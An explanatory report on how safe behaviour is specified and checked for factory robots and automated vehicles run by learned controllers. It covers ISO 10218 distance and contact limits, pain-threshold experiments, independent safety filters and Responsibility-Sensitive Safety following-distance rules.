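# Safety of robots and vehicles run by learned controllers: how safe action near people is specified and checked in factories and on roads

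## Background: robots and vehicles run by learned controllers

Robot arms, humanoid robots and driverless cars are heavy machines that move among people, and a growing number of them are run by learned controllers. A learned controller, which engineers also call a policy, is software trained on data to turn sensor readings into motion commands. A car usually weighs more than a tonne. Some humanoid robots now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, and a factory arm can swing a load faster than a person can step aside. Engineers could look up an older robot's next movement in its written program, but nobody writes down a learned controller's movements in advance, so engineers need another way to keep the people nearby safe.

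### Machine safety before learning

Engineers had a standard procedure for dangerous machines long before machines learned from data. They first list the hazards, meaning anything about the machine that could hurt someone, such as a gripper that closes or an arm that swings towards a wall. For each hazard they estimate the risk, which combines the severity of the injury with its probability. IFA (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, breaks the probability down into how much time people spend exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could still get out of the way. The engineers then reduce the risk in an order that European law has imposed on machine builders since 1995. They remove the hazard by design where they can, guard against what remains, and only then rely on warnings and training.

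Two early deaths show why safety design should rely on warnings only as a last resort. In January 1979 Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Michigan after problems with the automated retrieval system. A one-ton transfer vehicle, still running, struck him from behind and killed him. A jury awarded $10 million against the manufacturer, Litton. Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, a Michigan Supreme Court opinion on who should bear the cost, described the machine as malfunctioning. In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, went to repair a robot behind a safety fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the power, but he climbed over it and accidentally started the robot, which killed him, as Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. His colleagues did not know how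 to switch it off.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) compared a death at an American die-casting plant in 1984 with four deaths in Japan. In all five cases, an experienced worker had gone into the robot's work area to fix a problem, bypassed a safety measure, and been caught between the robot and another piece of equipment. The American robot stalled against the man's chest but kept pressing because it had not finished its programmed path. After that death, NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when opened, backed up by light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors in case someone climbs over.

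Such a gate performs a safety function, a function of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Engineers keep these functions few and simple. When the gate opens, a switch detects it, a logic unit switches off the drive, and the motor stops. Engineers can add the estimated failure rates of the switch, logic unit and drive to get one rate for the whole chain. Under the standard ISO 13849, that rate corresponds to a performance level, a grade from a to e that limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

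| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The level that a function needs depends on whether the injury would be permanent, whether people are in the danger zone often (say, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long periods, and whether they could still avoid the accident. The function needs level e if all three answers are the worst, and level a if all three are the mildest. In verification, engineers then compare the finished design with its specification, which includes checking that the level achieved is at least the level required. In validation, they check whether the function does its job in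 use, in this case whether the robot comes to rest before a person who opens the gate can reach it.

A safety envelope is the set of speeds, distances, forces and places within which a machine's action counts as safe. The envelope for a fenced robot is crude. The arm may move in any way inside the fence while the gate is shut, but must stand still while it is open. If a technician has to stand beside the arm to program it, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, adds limits for robots that share space with workers.

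With the fence in place, people don't have to predict how the arm will move, which they could never do perfectly. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for American workplace inspectors, a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. A change in either, or a rarely used branch of the program, can produce a movement that people nearby don't expect. An engineer could still trace that movement to an instruction afterwards and change the instruction.

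### How training produces a controller

A learned controller is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set during training. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task by guiding the arm or driving the car while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Training adjusts the weights until the network's commands come close to the recorded ones. In reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrator, the controller tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a formula scores the results, for example by adding points for a part placed in the right bin and subtracting points for a collision. Training then shifts the weights towards actions that raise the expected total score. Developers often use imitation learning to get a passable controller and reinforcement learning to improve it.

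Both methods typically optimise an average. An event that appears once in a million recorded frames barely changes that average, no matter how serious a mistake would be, and a harm that the scoring formula omits has no effect on it.

Errors can also compound in a controller trained by imitation, because one wrong command can take the machine into situations its training data don't cover. Suppose a controller issues ten commands a second and gets one in a thousand wrong in situations like those in its training data. If it recovers at once from each error, it issues 0.6 wrong commands a minute on average. In the worst case, every command after the first error is also wrong, and the expected number of wrong commands in the first minute is the sum of 1 − 0.999ᵗ for t from 1 to 600, or about 149. A controller that sometimes recovers falls between the two figures. Developers limit this compounding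 by recording how a person gets back on course from bad positions, though they cannot record every bad position.

Engineers mostly cannot tell what a learned controller will do somewhere new by reading its software. The program text describes the arithmetic, but the behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, and engineers generally cannot identify the ones that amount to a rule such as "slow down near children". They also cannot try every input, because a single small colour image, 224 pixels on a side, contains 150,528 numbers, and a controller may receive many images a second.

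Mint's report calls traditional industrial robots "deterministic" and humanoids that run on AI "probabilistic". This is roughly right but can mislead, because only some learned controllers use random numbers to select a movement. Many always return the same command for the same input, but this is little help in a kitchen or on a street, where exactly the same input almost never occurs twice.

The most general learned controllers for robots are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, produced movements as strings of numbers, the same way it produced words. It could pick up a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal, although nobody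 had demonstrated that request on a robot. VLAs are attractive because they can follow instructions that were never demonstrated, but this also makes them hard to assess, because nobody can list everything such a robot might do.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within stated conditions. In a partly learned system, networks detect other road users and predict their paths, and a planner that may include hand-written rules chooses the car's path. In an end-to-end system, training shapes every step from camera images to a path or steering command. The difference matters for safety because another program can check the list of detected objects that a partly learned system produces, and an end-to-end system need not produce such a list.

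A car in traffic can't be fenced off from people the way a factory robot can. The nearest substitute is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system (ADS) is meant to drive. A company might restrict its cars to mapped city streets below a certain speed and keep them parked in snow. This removes many situations that the controller would handle badly, but the cars still have to drive near pedestrians.

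### Faults and misjudgements

A machine can injure someone because of a fault, such as a leaking brake line, a stuck switch or a failed camera. It can also injure someone when every component works to specification but the system misinterprets the scene, which is called a misjudgement here.

Robots misjudged situations before they had learned controllers. In one accident described in OSHA's manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, the robot resumed its path, and the arm hit the worker. No part had failed, but the cell's designer had treated a clear beam as permission for the robot to move. IFA would class this as a systematic fault, an error present in a system from its design onwards, rather than a random hardware failure. A learned controller's misjudgement is similar in that replacing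 parts won't fix it. It may be harder to correct, though, because an engineer can rewrite the rule about the beam, while a network may contain no single rule to rewrite. Retraining the network may fix one case and make others worse.

With learned controllers, there is good reason to expect misjudgements to be the main source of danger. Suppose an arm picks up 60 objects an hour, its controller misreads one scene in 10,000, and one misreading in a hundred endangers a person. These figures are invented but not pessimistic. They give 0.00006 dangerous misjudgements an hour, which is 60 times the highest failure rate that performance level d permits. Better switches and motors would not lower this rate.

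Duplication also protects less well against a network's mistakes than against random hardware failures. Engineers protect a safety function against random failure by giving it two channels, since two independent switches seldom fail in the same hour. But two copies of one network, given the same image, can make the same mistake at the same time. Networks trained differently will share fewer mistakes, though their training data may well have the same gaps. Self-tests can find a dead camera, but they can't easily catch a wrong answer from a working network, because it looks like any other answer. Partly for this reason, the car industry has separate standards for faults and for misjudgements.

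### A controller that proposes and a checker that can refuse

If bad commands can't be ruled out, the next best protection is to stop them from reaching the motors. In the most common design, the learned controller only proposes an action. A separate and much simpler program, the safety filter, uses the machine's measured position and speed and the distance to the nearest person to check whether the action would keep the machine inside the safety envelope. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with others, such as a slower movement or a stop. Some filters compute the smallest change that makes the command safe. The cycle repeats many times a second.

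The idea of an independent safety checker comes from ordinary robot safety. OSHA defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion and is independent of the control program, so an error in the program cannot switch it off. Independence makes the newer design appealing because only the checker has to reach a high performance level. Developers can retrain the learned controller without proving anything new about it, as long as the checker's assumptions about the machine still hold.

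A checker can prevent only the hazards it can measure. A laser scanner may detect something 80 centimetres away, which is enough to enforce a rule about distance. A rule that treats people differently from boxes needs a program that tells them apart. That program is often a trained network, so the checker, like the controller, can make mistakes. The envelope can also leave out an important hazard. OSHA warns that even a robot with a three-kilogram payload can be part of a very dangerous application, and a filter that limits only the arm's speed applies the same limit whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife.

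Some developers therefore want the checker to have more information. Nvidia, the chip designer, has announced a safety system for humanoids. Its robotics director, Amit Goel, told the Journal that the system's "safety brain" and "functional brain" exchange information often. This should reduce needless stops, but every signal the checker accepts from the learned controller is also a way for one mistake to affect both.

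Stopping is not always safe either. An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely, although the 1984 death shows that a stalled machine may still be pressing on someone. A two-legged robot that loses power can fall on a person nearby, and a car that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind. For machines like these, the checker needs a fallback that is itself a skilled movement, which makes the checker a more complex program.

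Several kinds of evidence help show whether a robot or vehicle run by a learned controller is safe enough to work near people, and each covers only part of the question. A mathematical proof can cover every situation within a model, including those nobody thought to test, but it holds for the real machine only as far as the model's assumptions do, for instance about how fast a person can walk. Laboratory and track tests use the real machine in situations the testers chose. Statistics from service also cover unplanned situations, but people must be exposed to the risk before the data exist, and collecting enough data takes a lot of running time. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, an operator needs about three million hours without one. An investigation can establish how one accident happened, down to the sensor reading and the command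 that followed, and can reveal a hazard nobody had identified, but it does not show how often the same thing will happen again.

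## Distance, speed and contact limits for robots near workers

ISO 10218 allows a moving robot to share space with workers in two main ways. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but the force and pressure of the contact must stay below set limits. Both methods limit the robot's speed. For the first, the speed limit depends on how fast people walk and how quickly the robot stops. The evidence on these is much stronger than the evidence behind the contact limits, which depend on how hard a machine can strike or squeeze a person before it hurts.

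### What changed in 2025

Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine a robot with a tool, a task and the surrounding machinery. The 2011 edition named the ways of sharing space but gave integrators few details. In 2016 a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added a distance formula, contact limits for 29 places on the body and a way to measure contact forces. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts and found that the 2025 edition had absorbed most of the specification into Part 2. The distance formula is now binding. The body limits and the measuring method are in annexes that are formally only guidance, but the main text refers to the limits and requires integrators to measure the force and pressure of contacts.

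The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the tool, the workpiece, the task program and the machines around the robot. A light arm with rounded edges may be harmless while it moves foam blocks in the open, but the same arm could drive a screwdriver bit into a hand or trap fingers against a steel fixture. Certifying the arm can't rule this out, because the manufacturer doesn't know what the buyer will attach to it or where it will be installed. So the integrator has to assess the whole application. Part 2 now lists 22 kinds of task to consider, including software integration and disposal, up from ten in the 2011 edition.

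Part 1 still sets some requirements for the arm itself. It now puts a robot in Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag) and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. All other robots are in Class II. The safety functions of a Class II robot must reach performance level d, while Class I needs only level b, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures. This seems reasonable for such a weak machine, but a Class I robot can still hurt someone. In the experiments described below, the median clamping force at which people reported pain was about 36 newtons at both the temple and the abdomen.

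The standard covers industrial robots only. Its scope excludes medical robots, home robots and service robots that deal with the public.

### The distance rule

The protective separation distance is the gap a robot needs to stop before a person reaches it. Suppose a robot is moving towards someone at speed v. The sensors, safety computer and brakes take time T to respond, and the robot covers vT in that time. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a, which takes v/a seconds and another v²/(2a) metres. Meanwhile the person keeps walking towards the robot at speed vₕ and covers vₕ(T + v/a).

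Engineers add a margin, C, for two reasons. An arm can reach some way past the edge of a sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the measured positions of the person and the robot both contain errors. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, write these margins as three separate terms, but only their sum matters here. The actual distance S must be at least the total:

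S ≥ vₕ(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

To find the highest permitted speed, set the two sides equal, multiply by 2a and complete the square:

(v + aT + vₕ)² = vₕ² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)

Taking the square root then gives the speed limit:

vₘₐₓ = √(vₕ² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − vₕ

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give realistic values for a mid-sized arm: a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a margin of 0.25 metres. They assume that the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed in ISO 13855, a standard on the placement of safety sensors. With these values, the robot may approach at up to 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 metre away and up to 1.4 m/s at 2 metres. It must be stationary when the person is 0.49 metres away, which is the margin plus the 0.24 metres that the person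 walks during the reaction time.

The person's own movement accounts for most of the distance at 1 metre:

| What uses up the distance | Formula | Share of 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | vₕ(T + v/a) | 0.60 m |
| The robot moves before its brakes act | vT | 0.085 m |
| The robot brakes | v²/(2a) | 0.064 m |
| Intrusion and measurement margins | C | 0.25 m |

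The limit is therefore sensitive to the assumed walking speed. Zhang and colleagues assumed 0.8 m/s because their workspace was small, and that value would raise the permitted speed at 1 metre from 0.56 to 0.95 m/s. Underestimating a person's speed is dangerous. If someone ran at the robot at 3 m/s, the robot moving at 0.56 m/s would need about 1.5 metres to stop in time, but would have only 1 metre under the rule. Delays also lower the permitted speed. Zhang and colleagues tracked hands with a camera system that updated ten times a second, and adding a tenth of a second to the reaction time in the example would cut the permitted speed at 1 metre to 0.36 m/s.

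A robot that obeys the rule can lose a lot of time. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm repeating a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 cycles. They also developed a version of the rule that uses a barrier function and the person's measured acceleration. It is a type of run-time filter, a method discussed later. In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025) kept the standard rule but let the robot change its path when a person got in the way. In their tests, this made the robot up to 60% more efficient than standard approaches.

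Factories usually use a simpler arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors a fixed zone on the floor and stops the robot when anyone steps into it. A larger zone allows the robot to move faster, but more passers-by walk into it and stop the robot unnecessarily. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, recorded where people stood and walked around two working cells over several shifts. For one cell, they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. With the values in the worked example, that would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s. Productivity nevertheless rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test period.

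The system used a trained network to locate people in camera images, but only to help recommend a new zone. A safety engineer reviewed the zone, and the existing scanner kept enforcing it, so a mistake by the network could waste time but couldn't disable a stop. The companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. Even then, they were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change means a new risk assessment. That could be a problem for developers who expect to retrain a robot's controller every few weeks.

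### The contact rule

If contact is allowed, the robot must be slow enough that the collision doesn't exceed the force limit for the body part it hits. The usual model treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. When a robot of effective mass mᵣ hits a body part of effective mass mₕ, the energy that goes into squeezing the spring is ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, defined by 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ. It is always smaller than either mass, because part of the robot's energy goes into pushing the body part away instead of compressing it. A spring of stiffness k that reaches a peak force F has absorbed F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

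v = F / √(μk)

A robot's effective mass is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. It depends on the arm's mass, its posture and the load it carries.

This rough worked example uses measurements from *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report on pain experiments in Magdeburg, Germany. When a pendulum with a small metal face struck the back of the hand, the median force at the onset of pain was 85 newtons and the median tissue deformation was 6.3 millimetres. Dividing the force by the deformation gives a stiffness of about 13.5 newtons per millimetre. At the breastbone, the medians were 43 newtons and 9.3 millimetres, which gives 4.6 newtons per millimetre. The body masses in the table are assumptions, and the robot masses match the two pendulum weights used in the experiments.

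| Contact | Assumed body mass | Speed limit, 16.5 kg robot | Speed limit, 6.5 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 0.96 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| Breastbone | 40 kg | 0.18 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Back of the hand, held against a table | very large | 0.18 m/s | 0.29 m/s |

A free hand gets knocked aside, so the robot's mass hardly matters. A chest doesn't move away as easily, so a lighter robot arm helps. The last row shows why integrators worry so much about trapping. If there is a table behind the hand, the same robot needs a speed limit five times lower. It must also stop pushing after contact, because people tolerate less force in a sustained squeeze than in a brief blow. The standard calls a squeeze quasi-static contact and a blow transient contact, and it sets separate limits for them.

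These speeds are probably a little too high. Soft tissue compresses easily at first and then stiffens, so it absorbs less energy than the model's spring before reaching the same force. The speeds also correspond to the median pain threshold, whereas integrators using the standard would take the limits from its annex.

A robot can combine the distance rule with the contact limits. With the values used above, the distance rule permits less than 0.18 m/s once a person is within about 0.64 metres. An arm that met the contact limits could keep moving at 0.18 m/s inside that distance instead of stopping.

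Braking after contact does little to protect a worker from a blow. In a later experiment with 37 young men, reported in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, the force on the upper arm or thigh peaked on average 28 to 41 milliseconds after first contact. The robot arm in the worked example needs 150 milliseconds just to react, so it must already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone.

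### The experiments behind the limits

The pressure limits for clamping in ISO/TS 15066 came from a team at the University of Mainz, which measured how much clamping pressure 100 people could take at 29 places on the body before it began to hurt. The force limits for blunt surfaces and the limits for impacts came from a literature survey, and the committee labelled them provisional. Few earlier studies had looked for the onset of pain, and most of those covered only a handful of body parts or very small groups.

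Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, worked with doctors at the city's university to replace the estimates by testing 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. The researchers left out the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nearby nerves and make a volunteer lose consciousness. Each group of volunteers was tested on only certain body parts and types of load.

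To test clamping, the experimenter turned a crank that slowly pressed a probe into the body until the volunteer pressed a switch to report slight pain. To test impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot repeatedly, a little faster each time, up to 1.25 m/s, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they wouldn't tense up before a blow. The probes were a 14-millimetre aluminium square with rounded edges and a 30-millimetre foam disc that stood in for a blunt, padded surface.

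The table gives results for the foam disc from Behrens and Pliske. The hand values are for the non-dominant hand.

| Place | Clamping: median | Clamping: 75th percentile | Impact: median | Impact: 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 36 N | 70 N | 59 N | 84 N |
| Jaw muscle | 22 N | 51 N | 48 N | 71 N |
| Breastbone | 59 N | 90 N | 68 N | 111 N |
| Abdomen | 36 N | 63 N | 51 N | 82 N |
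| Back of the hand | 107 N | 143 N | 188 N | 253 N |
| Thigh | 106 N | 162 N | 155 N | 223 N |

People tolerated more force in impacts than in clamping at every place tested, and more force from the broad probe than from the small one. At the back of the hand, the median force tolerated in an impact was 188 newtons with the foam disc and 85 with the aluminium square. The standard therefore limits both force, to protect against broad, blunt surfaces, and pressure, to protect against small, hard ones. Tolerance also varied widely between people, with some volunteers reporting pain from a 15-newton blow to the breastbone and others reporting none until about 240 newtons.

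Limits based on such data usually sit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, the force at which three quarters of the group have already reported pain. The margin against injury is larger. None of the Magdeburg volunteers was injured, and pilot studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain does. Contact at the limit is not pain-free, since it would hurt many people slightly, but it should injure very few, which makes the limit defensible.

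The limits also depend on who works in the factory. Men had higher thresholds than women at 13 of the 23 places where the Magdeburg team tested both sexes, counting both hands as one. The team found no reliable difference on the head or the fingers, but at the breastbone men tolerated about 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as women. The team calculated its proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male, which gave 110 newtons for a blunt blow to the breastbone. By the team's statistical model, a blow of that force would hurt about 60% of men and 90% of women. Only ten men and ten women took this test, so the percentages are rough, but an integrator has good reason to choose a lower limit for a line staffed mostly by women.

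The part of ISO/TS 15066 that was based on experiments also has a problem. The Magdeburg team repeated the Mainz clamping test on eleven people with the same kind of probe. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times as high as Magdeburg's. For the abdomen, Mainz reported 335 newtons per square centimetre and Magdeburg 49. Even if the probe had pressed on only one square centimetre of skin, the Mainz pressure would imply a force of about 335 newtons, but the Mainz team measured 36. A separate experiment on 90 men gave pressures much closer to Magdeburg's, on average about 20% higher. Eleven people are a small control group, but the mismatch between pressure and force in the Mainz data suggests that the Mainz pressure measurements were too high, which is an error in the unsafe direction.

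Behrens and Pliske wanted their results to go into the revision of ISO/TS 15066, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition kept the limit values from 2016. If so, integrators still use impact limits that a committee estimated from the literature and considered provisional, years after Behrens and Pliske measured better ones.

### Measuring contact on a real robot

Integrators test contact by driving the robot into an instrument that stands in for a body part. The instrument has a force sensor behind a spring, a soft layer on top to imitate flesh, and a film that records how the pressure is distributed. The integrators then compare the readings with the limits for that body part.

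The instrument has to be about as stiff as the body part it replaces. In the contact formula, peak force at a given speed grows with the square root of stiffness, so a spring that is too soft makes the robot look safer than it is. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) point out in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 came from the same literature survey as the provisional limits, and that nobody had checked them on people. They warn that using new limits with the old springs would produce wrong results and could put workers at risk.

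Behrens and Zimmermann therefore derived new stiffness values from the Magdeburg pendulum tests. They grouped similar body parts so that each part would not need its own spring, and accepted an error of up to 25% in stiffness. By the formula, the force on a body part 25% stiffer than the spring would be about 12% higher than the instrument shows, which is small compared with the differences between people.

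Choosing where to measure is harder, because an arm can touch a person at any point along its path, with any part of its surface, and an integrator can test only some of these contacts. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators rely on experience to choose the critical points, and suggest using simulation to find where forces are likely to be highest. Experience helps a lot with an ordinary robot, because the arm repeats one path with one tool. The integrator can follow it through a cycle, look for places where it comes close to a table or fixture, and measure there.

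### When the controller is learned

None of the changes Hartmann and colleagues single out concerns controllers trained on data. The distance rule mostly still works for these controllers, because a separate safety function can cap the robot's speed according to the distance to the nearest person, regardless of why the controller commanded a higher speed. But the rule depends on how hard the robot can brake, and a learned controller may pick up an object that its engineers didn't plan for. If a heavy object reduced the deceleration in the example from 2.5 to 1.5 m/s², the robot moving at 0.56 m/s would need 1.28 metres instead of 1. A long object can also make the measured distance wrong. If the arm is holding a metre-long pipe, the relevant distance is from the person to the end of the pipe, and a system that measures to the gripper will overestimate it by up to a metre.

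Compliance with the contact rule is harder to show, because the evidence comes from measuring particular contacts. A learned controller may reach for the same part from a different angle each time, and so pass close to a fixture that the integrator never considered a trapping hazard. A different posture also changes the arm's effective mass. After retraining, the robot may move in ways the integrator didn't measure, even though the arm, tool and task are the same.

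A robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA) adds a further problem because its tool can change. Someone can ask it to fetch a sponge and then a pair of scissors. People could take less than half as much force on the back of the hand from the small aluminium square as from the foam disc, even though the square had rounded edges. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp surfaces where a robot may touch people, so the limits don't cover scissors at all.

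Integrators can deal with some of this by making the old assumptions true again. They can fit a single padded tool, restrict what the robot may pick up, and use safety-rated software limits to keep the arm away from surfaces where it could trap someone. They can also set a single speed limit based on the worst contact the arm could make anywhere in its workspace. In the worked example, that limit would be 0.18 m/s or less, so the arm would take more than five seconds to move a metre. Running the robot faster requires tighter restrictions on what it handles and how it moves, and each restriction removes some of the flexibility that would lead a factory to buy a VLA.

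## Following distances and the careful human driver as the standard for vehicles

The distance rule for factory robots assumes that anyone nearby might walk towards the machine at any moment. A car designed on the same assumption could hardly move. Suppose it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². A pedestrian standing 1 metre from its path and walking at 1.6 m/s could be in the way after 0.625 seconds. To stop by then, the car could travel no faster than 1 m/s, which is slower than the pedestrian.

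Stopping doesn't make a car safe either. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) described a car surrounded by others in the middle of a busy highway. The car can't guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no road user can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour.

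Drivers rely on assumptions about what other road users will do. They expect a pedestrian at a red light to keep waiting, and they don't expect the car in front to stop instantly. A safety standard for an automated driving system has to specify which of these assumptions the system may make. One approach is to express them as numbers in formulas. Another is to compare the system's performance with what a careful human driver would have managed in the same situation.

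### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. So they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules whose effect engineers can prove. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident, though it may still be in one.

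The basic rule concerns the gap to the car in front. RSS assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car notices only after its response time and then brakes fairly gently. The minimum gap is the rear car's total travel minus the front car's stopping distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

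In one example, a car follows another at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 7.75 metres before it brakes, reaching 16 m/s, and another 32 metres while braking. The front car stops in about 14.1 metres, so the minimum gap is 25.7 metres. With a response time of 1 second, it would be 38.1 metres.

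When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make a "proper response", as RSS terms it. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops before then, it must stay stopped. This prevents rear-end collisions because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide. At the moment it does, it equals d, which is by definition enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the result for this rule with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

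In traffic, the car calculates a response to each nearby road user separately and applies the strictest one. This is possible because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with the need to brake for someone in front.

Cars in adjacent lanes are often side by side, so RSS also needs a sideways rule. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then straighten out. If a car drifts towards its neighbour at speed s, accelerates sideways at up to c and then brakes sideways at e or harder, it moves over by

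sρ + ½cρ² + (s + cρ)²/(2e)

The minimum sideways gap is the sum of this distance for the two cars, plus a small margin because nobody drives in a perfectly straight line. With illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 0.2 m/s² for c and 0.8 m/s² for e, two cars going straight need about 6 centimetres plus the margin. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about 53 centimetres plus the margin.

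A situation is dangerous only if both gaps are too small, and the proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. A driver who comes up too close behind another car has to brake. A driver who swerves into a lane just ahead of someone has to stop moving sideways, so RSS holds that driver responsible for a reckless cut-in. The other driver must still avoid the accident if they can do so by braking or steering without causing another one.

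### Right of way, pedestrians and hidden road users

At a junction, a car on the road with priority may drive on normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering. But a driver with priority must still avoid a collision where possible. For example, if a car is stuck in the junction against a red light, a driver with a green light must stop if there is enough room to do so.

The RSS rules for pedestrians are much the same, with different values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider someone standing in a residential street who takes half a second to respond and can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s². That person could move half a metre before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside that radius. A pedestrian waiting at a red light gets less protection, because the car may pass at normal speed and isn't responsible under RSS if the pedestrian steps out when it is too late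 to stop. The proof concerns who causes a collision, so it doesn't rule out a pedestrian's death in one that the car didn't cause.

RSS requires a car to allow for road users it can't see, but only for those behaving reasonably. A car pulling out from behind a building must expect traffic on the main road up to some maximum speed. If it had to expect traffic at any speed, it could never pull out. On a highway, a car may assume that the driver ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front. Otherwise it would have to be ready for that driver to swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary car. At 30 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s², stopping in time would take a gap of 45 metres even if the car reacted instantly, and drivers often leave much less.

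The assumption about children behind parked cars is harder to accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't enter its path faster than a set sideways speed. If that limit is low, the car barely has to slow down beside a row of parked cars near a school, where a careful driver would slow down.

### Choosing the assumptions

Small changes to the assumptions have large effects on traffic. The table changes one value at a time in the 15 m/s example. The traffic figures assume every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

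| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 25.7 m | 1,790 |
| Response time of 1 s | 38.1 m | 1,270 |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 2,120 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 15.0 m | 2,770 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 39.8 m | 1,220 |

An optimistic value fits more cars on the road, but the proof fails more often. Suppose the front car in the original example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 2.8 metres less than the formula assumes, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). The rear car's controller can't determine how good the front car's brakes are. Assuming extremely good brakes would protect against this, but would require a gap that few drivers would leave.

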